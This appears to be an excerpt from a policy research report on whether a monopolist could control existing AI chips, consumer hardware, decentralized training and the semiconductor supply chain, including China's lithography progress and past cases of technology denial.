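Chips and home computers already sold would keep working even if a monopolist stopped every new sale and silenced every researcher. The monopolist would have to register, move, buy or disable them, or wait for them to fail. The difficulty depends on how many there are, who has them, and whether they can train an advanced model or only run one.

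### Who holds the AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, close to the 22 million implied by the smuggling study. Probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because new chips can take months to install. An annual AI report summarised by the Taipei Times (2026) gives 17.1 million.

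Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. That growth took the total sold from about 12 million H100-equivalents to about 31 million. At the same pace, it would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

A few companies own most of these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

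An American monopolist could therefore reach most of the world's AI chips by giving orders to five companies subject to US law. But the other 29% of the 2025 total is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2,000 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. China's share would be the hardest to reach, and China keeps adding new chips. Chipmakers shipped about two million AI processors there in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei supplied 572,000 of them, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

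Owners rent out much of this compute. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all from other companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply. The rest ran smaller companies' models, scientific software, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. A monopolist that seized chips indiscriminately would shut down many businesses that have nothing to do with advanced AI.

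H100-equivalents also measure only peak speed, while real performance depends on how much data a chip can hold in memory and how quickly it can exchange data with neighbouring chips. Li found that the world's capacity for inference in long, multi-step tasks grew 4.6-fold in the year when peak speed grew 2.6-fold. According to a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided half of the peak speed but about 73% of this inference capacity. These capacity figures are calculated, and in a test with one real model the newest Blackwell system reached only about half of its calculated capacity. According to Epoch AI, the conversion to H100-equivalents is most accurate for training, so it suits a monopolist mainly concerned with training runs.

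### Gaming cards, consoles and phones

Home devices far outnumber AI chips, but each is much weaker. The table assumes round numbers for how many are in use and how fast an average one is, so it gives only a sense of scale.

| Device | Assumed number in use | Peak speed compared with an H100 | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics cards | 150 million | 5% | 7.5 million |
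| Workstation graphics cards | 20 million | 10% | 2 million |
| Current game consoles | 120 million | 2% | 2.4 million |
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 0.1% | 5 million |

The total is about 17 million H100-equivalents, more than half the mid-2026 figure for AI chips. Very little of it would be useful for training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, while Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32, and a console has about 16, shared across all its tasks.

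Slow connections between devices are a bigger obstacle. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips in a training run have to update one another several times a second. H100s in the same server can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second, while a typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is 120,000 times slower. With the simplest way of dividing the work, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

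The best gaming cards are a partial exception, because an owner can put many of them in one room. An RTX 5090 has about two-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so 38 of them would reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored sites. At just under $2,500 each, they would cost about $95,000. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. The cheaper cluster would train a large model far less efficiently, but a rule that covered only data-center chips would miss it. The United States has already found it hard to separate the two kinds of chip, and in 2023 it restricted exports to China of the RTX 4090, then the top gaming card.

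### Why running a model is easier than training one

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. According to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki, a single RTX 5090 can run open-weight models of up to about 40 billion parameters that match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI adds that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

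A home computer can run such a model because each answer takes little arithmetic. A model with 40 billion parameters needs roughly 80 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word), so a thousand-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹³ operations. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes as many operations as 125 billion of these answers, because the developer has to pass trillions of tokens through the model. At 40% utilisation, one RTX 5090 would need almost 1,900 years to complete the run.

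Home computers mostly spread capabilities that somebody else has already paid to create. If a monopolist stopped new open-weight releases, owners of gaming cards could still use every model already downloaded, but they would no longer get better ones each year, except by training the old ones further.

### Training across scattered machines

Several companies are trying to train models on machines in many different places, connected by the internet. If they succeeded at a large scale, a monopolist could no longer ignore small groups of chips, since many small groups could do the work of a data center.

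*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large company splitting one training run among its own distant data centers, which is much less of a problem for a monopolist. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still need an average of more than 800 megawatts, so satellites could find it.

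Epoch AI found that by December 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The best known are Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion. xAI's Grok 4 used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the top of that range.

The gap between frontier training runs and the largest runs conducted over the internet is narrowing. Since 2020, the internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends held, frontier runs would be about 250 times larger at the end of 2026, and the gap would close around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts the trends will hold, because the internet projects would struggle to collect enough chips. It thinks the projects' networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but does not expect them to catch up with the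 frontier this decade.

The low end of that range comes from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Spreading a training run across many locations also wastes compute. Going from one location to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a run spread over 10,000 locations would need about six times as many FLOP as one in a single location. In 100 days, a network the size of Folding@home could therefore match an ordinary run of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

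That is far below the frontier, but over three times the size at which MIRI's proposed ban begins. The largest active network in December 2025, run by Covenant AI, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days. Whether scattered training threatens a monopoly therefore depends almost entirely on where the monopolist sets its threshold. Scattered training already matters to a regime that restricts small clusters, but a regime that restricts only frontier training can ignore it for several years.

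A project that needs thousands of strangers' computers is also hard to keep secret. Folding@home recruited volunteers by advertising, and anyone could join, including an investigator. Today's networks operate openly because no law forbids them. A monopolist could shut down the companies that run them and would then face the smaller problem of private groups whose members trust one another.

### Registration and monitored sites

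MIRI's draft treaty allows 120 days to gather existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and domestic police to share the search. They would add mandatory reports and surprise inspections to the methods for finding hidden data centers. Most owners would only have to register their chips, because the chips are already in large data centers.

Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in such data centers. If so, the remaining 1% of 31 million H100-equivalents is 310,000. At 1.4 kilowatts each, these chips would need about 430 megawatts, so one and a half sites the size of xAI's Colossus could hold them all. If each owner had 16 H100-equivalents, the authorities would have to deal with more than 19,000 owners. Finding the chips would be harder than moving them, which would be a modest engineering project. The missing share would be larger without access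 to China's records.

A buy-back might persuade some small owners to sell. Buying 310,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would cost $9.3 billion, and probably less for newer chips, which give more computing power per dollar. But the offer would have to exceed what owners could earn by keeping their chips, and Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. A covert project could also bid, and it may be willing to pay much more per chip than a government buying from everybody. The monopolist would have to control new production first, or sellers could spend the money on replacements.

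### What gun buy-backs achieved

Gun laws give some idea of how many people comply when a government tries to register or collect something widely owned. After a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons and paid owners to hand them in. The police collected roughly 60,000. Most guns in the country were unregistered, so nobody knew how many banned weapons there were. Estimates made for the police ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, which means the share handed in was somewhere between a quarter and nearly all.

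New York State's 2013 law let people keep the assault weapons they already had if they registered them. Owners had registered about 44,000 by 2015, while a rough but often-quoted estimate put the total in the state at a million. If that estimate is right, owners registered about 4% of the weapons.

A monopolist would have some advantages over both governments. It could use chipmakers' sales records to calculate how many AI chips were missing. Many gun owners also value the weapon itself, whereas most chip owners want the computing power and might accept rented capacity instead. Still, compliance would be lowest among the people who mattered most to the monopolist, such as groups planning covert projects, because they would have much more reason than a university to hide their servers.

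Even if 90% of owners surrendered their gaming cards, the 15 million left would have a combined peak speed equal to that of 750,000 H100s. They would pose little danger while scattered across millions of homes, but a covert project would have a large pool to buy from.

### Disabling chips from a distance

A monopolist would not have to find chips that their maker could disable remotely, by sending a command or not renewing a license. Few existing chips can be disabled this way, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software does not make it possible. The monopolist could require an update that adds this feature, but owners who wanted to keep using their chips would refuse to install it or disconnect their chips from the internet. If the chips were in a declared data center, the monopolist could cut off its electricity.

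Nvidia has tried to restrict how people use gaming cards they have bought. In 2021 it sold the RTX 3060 with software that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 outside programmers could bypass it on nearly all the restricted cards. The limit was only a commercial measure, and Nvidia could have put more effort into it, but building it in before sale gave it a better chance of working than anything a monopolist could add to cards already in people's homes.

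Makers have the most control over devices that regularly connect to their servers, such as consoles and phones, but these devices are the least useful for training AI.

### Waiting for the chips to wear out

If sales stopped, the stock of chips would shrink by itself. When a constant fraction fails each year, the number still working after t years is:

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−t/L)

S₀ is the number at the start and L is the average life in years. People often give L as about five years for data-center chips. That figure probably comes from company accounts, and no measurement of physical wear seems to support it. In 2025, Amazon spread the cost of some of its servers over five years, Meta over five and a half and Alphabet over six. These periods reflect how long a company expects a server to be worth using. A firm may scrap a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, but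 a covert project that cannot buy newer chips would keep it.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figures are "a matter of controversy". Failures during training give some further evidence. Meta recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If each one had permanently destroyed a chip, about 9% would fail each year, which makes L about 11 years. L could be longer, because some of those chips probably recovered or could be repaired, or shorter, because the chips were fairly new and may fail more often as they age.

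The table starts from the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026.

| Years after sales stop | Still working if L = 5 | Still working if L = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4 million | 19.7 million |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 12.5 million |
| 20 | 570,000 | 5 million |

If L is 5, the stock would take 46 years to fall below 2,900 H100-equivalents, the number needed for a single 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If L is 11, it would take 102 years. The formula becomes less reliable for small numbers, because an owner can store spare chips unused and repair broken machines with parts from others. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, each extra year of sales adds about five years of waiting at L = 5 and more than ten at L = 11.

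While the chips wear out, algorithmic progress reduces the number a covert project needs. Wear removes between 9% and 18% of the stock each year. If the compute required fell threefold a year, the surviving chips could support more forbidden runs each year even as their number shrank. If a ban on research slowed progress so much that the requirement took ten years to halve, falling about 7% a year, the number of possible runs would decline, though only slowly at L = 11. Waiting can therefore work only if the monopolist also suppresses research.

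### The burden on ordinary people

A regime covering small clusters would barely affect households, because someone would need about 38 RTX 5090s, or 800 game consoles, to reach 16 H100-equivalents. It would affect universities, start-ups, small cloud companies, and businesses such as animation studios that keep many graphics cards in one place. These owners would have to register their equipment, report when they sold it, and admit inspectors. Shops might have to record customers who bought dozens of powerful cards.

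A regime covering all hardware would apply to more than five billion devices. People would have to report a phone or computer when they bought it, sold it, gave it to a relative or threw it away, and the monopolist would need either inspectors in homes or monitoring software on every machine. If it checked each device once a year with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag over 50 million. New York's experience suggests that many people would not register their devices, so the authorities would also have to decide whether to prosecute them.

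A monopolist would accept that burden only if single home machines were dangerous. They are not yet dangerous for training. An RTX 5090 running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the amount of training compute at which even MIRI's draft requires approval. But one card is enough to run a model. If somebody leaked a model that could help its users make a biological weapon, a small-cluster regime would not stop people from using it at home, and the monopolist would have to choose between monitoring every capable computer and letting the model spread.

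## How long would control of chip factories last?

Buying up existing chips or waiting for them to wear out helps a monopolist only if nobody else can make new ones. The most advanced chips depend on a few firms in a few countries, so the monopolist could try to cut off supply from those firms. How long this works depends on how quickly an excluded country could build its own supply chain.

### The links in the chain

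Nvidia and its competitors design chips with software that comes mostly from three suppliers, then send the designs to a chip factory, or fab. The fab coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the wafer, and repeats the cycle dozens of times. Chipmakers label each generation of this process in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits. TSMC began production at 7 nm in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips.

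Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of them, called immersion machines, focus it through a layer of very pure water. To make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a shorter wavelength, ASML's machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The German company Zeiss takes months to produce the mirrors that focus the light. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and costs $200–300 million, and ASML makes only about 70 a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*.

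After a fab makes the processor, a packaging plant joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it working. A monopolist would have something to control at every stage.

| Link | Main suppliers | What a monopolist would have to control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Software licences and the movement of skilled staff |
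| Lithography | ASML, with Zeiss mirrors and Trumpf lasers | Sales, spare parts, repairs and the second-hand market |
| Other fab tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | The same |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Whose designs the fabs accept, and the number of wafers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Every sale of memory stacks |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | The count of finished processors |
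| Materials | Mostly Japanese makers of photoresist and wafers | Shipments to unapproved fabs |

The monopolist can stop an excluded country from making chips by withholding any one link in the supply chain that the country hasn't replaced. But the monopolist needs companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to obey it. Excluded countries also have some leverage. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and most of its rare-earth magnets, which chipmaking machines need.

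### Machines already sold

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. It can still import one immersion model capable of 7 nm production, the NXT:1980Di, although the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would block that too.

ASML says that about 95% of the lithography machines it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. But the machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, so a monopolist could make them less useful by refusing to service them. Since 2022, the United States has required Americans to get a licence to support advanced Chinese fabs. An owner cut off from service could train its own engineers and take some machines apart to repair others. If it started with 180 machines and took apart a tenth of those remaining each year, it would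 have about 63 after ten years.

The second-hand market is harder to close. Reuters found that Chinese engineers salvage parts from old ASML machines and buy other parts through intermediary companies that hide the real customer. International banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and auctions in China included older ASML machines as recently as October 2025. A monopolist would therefore need to register lithography machines as well as chips. There are far fewer machines than chips, and they are too large to smuggle easily in one piece, but their parts are small enough to smuggle.

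The monopolist would have a stronger tool for controlling EUV machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the ones at TSMC. No customer in China has ever bought an EUV machine.

### Would replacing the chain take over a decade?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI estimate that replicating the chip supply chain would probably take "over a decade, even for technologically advanced countries". The estimate appears in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give no calculation, and they describe the proposals around the estimate as first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative.

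The AI Futures Project has used ASML's history to make a more detailed estimate of when EUV machines made in China could support large-scale commercial production. It made the estimate in two ways, first by assuming that China will need as long as the world's industry did. An industry consortium started commercial EUV development in 1997, and TSMC used EUV to make 5 nm chips 23 years later, in 2020. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on what counts as a serious start, which gives 2038 or 2044. The second method compares China's EUV prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Those were 12 to 14 years from commercial 5 nm production, which gives 2037 to 2039.

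| Chinese-made machines in large-scale use | From the start of the effort | From the state of the machines in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, for 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates support the claim about a decade, but they come from one company's history. The AI Futures Project treats them as a starting point and lists reasons China could be faster or slower. China already knows which approaches worked, and can skip ASML's early experiments with xenon instead of tin. It has hired former ASML engineers, and its main state chip fund has $48 billion to invest in its current phase. But even for older DUV processes, Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the country's photoresist. Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to test domestic lithography machines, though ASML's progress depended on years of trials with TSMC, Samsung and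 Intel.

Most outside analysts agree with the slow forecast. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten years, though it expects high-volume immersion DUV production within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Goldman Sachs believes China's chipmaking capability is about 20 years behind ASML's, as Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* reports. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects faster progress, and predicted in March 2026 that China would have pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030.

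### China's EUV prototype

The prototype is the main reason to doubt the slow forecasts. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed the machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it, some working under false names, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers on the wider project. The machine generates EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 but did not produce commercially available chips until 2019.

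More recently, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source, one component of an EUV machine. The company says 90% of its parts are Chinese-made and promises to sell it within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source performs far below what commercial production requires. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. He thinks China could demonstrate a homemade EUV machine once, but is unlikely to have one fit for high-volume manufacturing within a decade.

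A monopolist should worry about a rival's first working EUV machine as well as its commercial chip production. Forecasters ask about commercial production because they want to know whether China can compete with American industry, but a government could secretly fund a fab too inefficient to survive in an open market. For example, a crude EUV machine that managed five exposures an hour and worked half the time would make about 21,900 exposures a year. If an advanced wafer needs 20 exposures, that is about 1,100 wafers, each with room for about 60 large AI chips. Even if only 30% of the chips worked, the machine would produce about 20,000 a year. If each matched an H100, together they could complete six simultaneous training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

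### What China already makes without EUV

China makes its best chips with DUV machines. To print finer details than a machine could manage in one exposure, fabs split the pattern across several, which takes longer and creates more defects. This is called multipatterning. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines that its fabs stockpiled before the restrictions. Domestic machines contribute little so far. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China is making about five immersion DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines also rely on foreign components, mostly Japanese, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

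China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, remains several years behind TSMC. Its newest process is in the 7 nm class and is much less efficient than its global competitors, according to a teardown of a Huawei phone processor (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Fifteen Chinese chip designers compete for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity (Liang and Li 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged in September 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking capacity cannot meet demand (Lianhe Zaobao, *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*).

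China plans to expand chip production quickly. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts its output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years and another 500,000 of capacity by 2030. These figures are presumably per month, the usual measure in the industry. The targets come from unnamed sources, and reaching them would require many more lithography machines than China now makes.

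Huawei has also moved up the release of its Ascend 960DT chip by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and intends to release the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Each generation should have about twice the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and says it will soon be able to link 100,000 in one cluster. DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Huawei says more than 1,000 systems based on an earlier chip, the 910C, are already in use (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). Using more chips takes more electricity, but an investor quoted in Gulf News thinks China can afford it because its electricity is cheap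 and the state subsidises the chips. Chinese companies still train their best models on Nvidia hardware.

Bessent's "many years behind" remark is consistent with all this if he meant the most advanced chips. He gave no number of years, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A monopolist would also need to know how much forbidden training an inferior chip industry could support. Suppose each Chinese chip has a third of an H100's speed, a wafer again holds 60 chips, and 30% of them work. A 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take 8,700 chips, or about 480 wafers. A fab producing 20,000 wafers a month would make that many in less than a day.

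The chips would still need memory. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and Huawei is designing its own. For some years, withholding memory or photoresist could be more effective than withholding EUV machines, because even China's existing fabs depend on foreign supplies.

### Other entrants and other methods

A country with access to the existing suppliers can catch up much faster. Japan had fallen far behind in advanced chips when a group of its companies founded Rapidus in 2022. With an ASML machine, technology from IBM and heavy government funding, Rapidus showed working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and planned mass production for 2027. This planned five-year timeline suggests that much of the delay for an excluded country comes from making the tools. A monopolist that wanted to prevent new countries from building advanced fabs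 would have to deny tools and technology to friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

An excluded country might also find a different way to print circuits. The Japanese company Canon sells a nanoimprint machine that presses the pattern into the resist like a stamp, but chipmakers have not yet adopted it widely. In the United States, xLight wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and send it to ASML's machines, while Substrate is developing X-ray lithography. A group linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing is working on an accelerator light source and has reportedly received money for a test site. The AI Futures Project thinks these projects are at an early stage and that there is an enormous gap between producing EUV light and building a commercial machine. If one succeeded, controlling ASML would no longer be enough to control who can make advanced chips.

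Huawei is trying to avoid the need for finer printing. Its LogicFolding method stacks layers of circuitry to shorten signal paths, and the company expects it to produce chips as dense as those of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Huawei has sold phones with a LogicFolding processor since October. Jacobs notes in *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines* that stacked circuits trap heat and that Huawei has published no independent performance data. Stacking also doesn't increase a fab's wafer output.

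### How long earlier denials lasted

Governments have tried before to keep important technologies from their rivals. Several of these efforts worked for years or decades, but none of those described here worked permanently.

The first modern case was uranium enrichment, which makes material for nuclear weapons. The United States had a working plant by 1945, and a 1946 law barred it from sharing the technology even with Britain, its wartime ally. By 1967 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all had enrichment plants. Some had help from spies or allies, and all four governments were willing to spend heavily.

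A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor on gas centrifuges, a more efficient method of enriching uranium, returned to Pakistan in 1975 with stolen designs. Supplier countries tightened their export rules, but Pakistan bought parts through front companies and was making highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft. Iran started its centrifuge programme in 1985, bought designs and parts from Khan's network, and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium in a working group of centrifuges for the first time. It faced sanctions and suppliers' refusals for much of those 21 years.

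From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers and other advanced equipment to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet Union had its first copies in the early 1970s. It kept copying Western designs, usually several years late, and had not caught up in mass-produced chips when it collapsed in 1991. Poor planning contributed at least as much to this lag as the controls did. The controls also depended on allies. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

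Denial can therefore hold a determined state back by ten to twenty years, and keep it behind the leader for longer. Nuclear technology is the closer comparison for a permanent monopoly, because a country doesn't need to match the leader's arsenal to have a bomb. Pakistan's centrifuges were inferior to Europe's but still produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Most countries never tried to enrich uranium, which made denial easier, but almost every large economy has a commercial reason to want better chips.

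### When older factories are good enough

EUV matters less as the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. Nvidia's chips from different years give a rough idea of what older processes can do. The table again assumes 100 days of training at 40% utilisation.

| Chip and year | Process | Made with EUV? | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips for 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 (2015) | 28 nm | No | 410,000 | 4,100 |
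| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | No | 23,000 | 230 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | No | 9,300 | 93 |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | Yes | 2,900 | 29 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020, and outside estimates suggest that it trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. Both chips were made without EUV, so even completely denying other countries EUV could not prevent training on that scale. Training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are impractical on 28 nm chips, but about 4,100 M40s, which are 28 nm chips, would be enough for 10²³ FLOP. At 250 watts each, they would draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. A newer 28 nm design would need fewer chips, because the M40 lacks the specialised circuits of later AI chips. However, older chips also have less memory and slower connections, so large models would need more of them than these figures suggest.

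If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, it drops from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP in about four years, well before most forecasters expect China to have commercial EUV. The monopolist would then have to supervise fabs that make chips for cars, phones and household appliances. Many countries have fabs that make chips at or near 28 nm. Inspectors could look for designs with the dense arithmetic circuits and fast memory connections that AI chips need, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be feasible at advanced fabs. Inspecting hundreds of ordinary fabs would be a much larger job.

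### AI-assisted engineering

AI could help excluded countries catch up in chipmaking sooner. An EUV machine relies on millions of lines of code, and the AI Futures Project expects that coding agents are already helping with this work. Later systems might improve simulations, run automated laboratories and get more information from each experiment. But engineers would still have to polish mirrors, test chemicals and run wafers through a real fab.

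A simple formula shows why those physical steps matter. If a share f of the work can go s times faster, a project that would have taken T years takes:

T × (1 − f + f ÷ s)

The AI Futures Project's earliest EUV date, 2037, is 12 years after the prototype. If AI made half the work ten times as fast, the 12 years would shrink to 6.6, and commercial production would begin around 2032. Even if AI did that half instantly, the other half, the physical work, would still take six years. Treating the physical half as fixed may be too pessimistic, since better simulation could reduce the number of experiments engineers need. Nobody has measured what share of lithography work AI could speed up.

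AI may also make ASML's know-how easier to steal. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), a Georgetown University researcher told a US congressional commission that stolen designs are not enough to build an EUV machine and keep it running, because much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of experienced engineers. As companies write down that knowledge for their AI agents, a hacker could copy more of it. The monopolist could use the best AI to strengthen its security, but it would also have the most to lose from a single theft.

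### A monopolist that owns the fabs

A monopolist could argue that it would restrict chipmaking more effectively than past export controls have. The United States does not own ASML or TSMC, so it had to persuade the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports, and the companies kept selling whatever the rules allowed because China was a valuable customer. A monopolist that owned every advanced fab and toolmaker could stop all sales, keep the machines on its own sites and pay engineers enough to stay. It could cut off photoresist, memory and spare parts to every outside fab on the same day, leaving no time to stockpile. Its machines would also keep improving, so a rival that copied today's EUV technology in 2040 would still be many years behind.

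This is a strong argument that the monopolist could keep its lead, and it might hold for several decades against countries with no chip industry. It is weaker against China, which already has fabs, DUV machines and a working EUV light source that the monopolist could not confiscate without force. A lead also gives little protection against capabilities that are dangerous even on old hardware, because the monopolist's next generation of fabs would make its own AI cheaper to train without slowing a rival's 7 nm chips.

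Ownership would also be difficult to acquire. TSMC's most advanced fabs are mainly in Taiwan, within reach of Chinese missiles, and an attack or a blockade would cut off the monopolist's supply along with everyone else's. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to hand over some of their most valuable companies, or lose control of them.

The closest existing attempt at joint control is Pax Silica, an American-led group that started in December 2025. In mid-November 2026 the United States signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, 2026). The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, including materials, components and knowledge, and to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks that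 the industry uses. Japan and South Korea are valuable members because Japan produces photoresist and South Korea produces memory chips. But neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, so the group lacks the governments with the most direct authority over ASML and TSMC.

China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form closed and exclusive groups in AI. The State Department had said when the initiative began that it was not meant to isolate any one country. The declaration promises fair conditions for private investment and innovation, and the initiative's members joined partly to protect their own AI industries. A monopolist would need the same governments to police the chip supply for decades while giving up advanced AI themselves.

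## Would other kinds of computer escape the rules?

Chips from older fabs do the same kind of arithmetic as an H100, so inspectors can count them in H100-equivalents. A rule written around today's AI chips might leave out computers that work on different principles. How much this matters depends on how the rule defines the hardware it controls and whether any of these computers can train a large model.

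### How the United States defines an AI chip

The US government has already had to rewrite its definition once. The October 2022 version covered only chips that exceeded a minimum speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on two products, the A800 and H800, and went on selling them to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the definition with a simpler one, based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per square millimetre.

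Scher and colleagues use the same measure in MIRI's draft treaty:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The factor of two is there because each step is one multiplication and one addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16, or 15,824.

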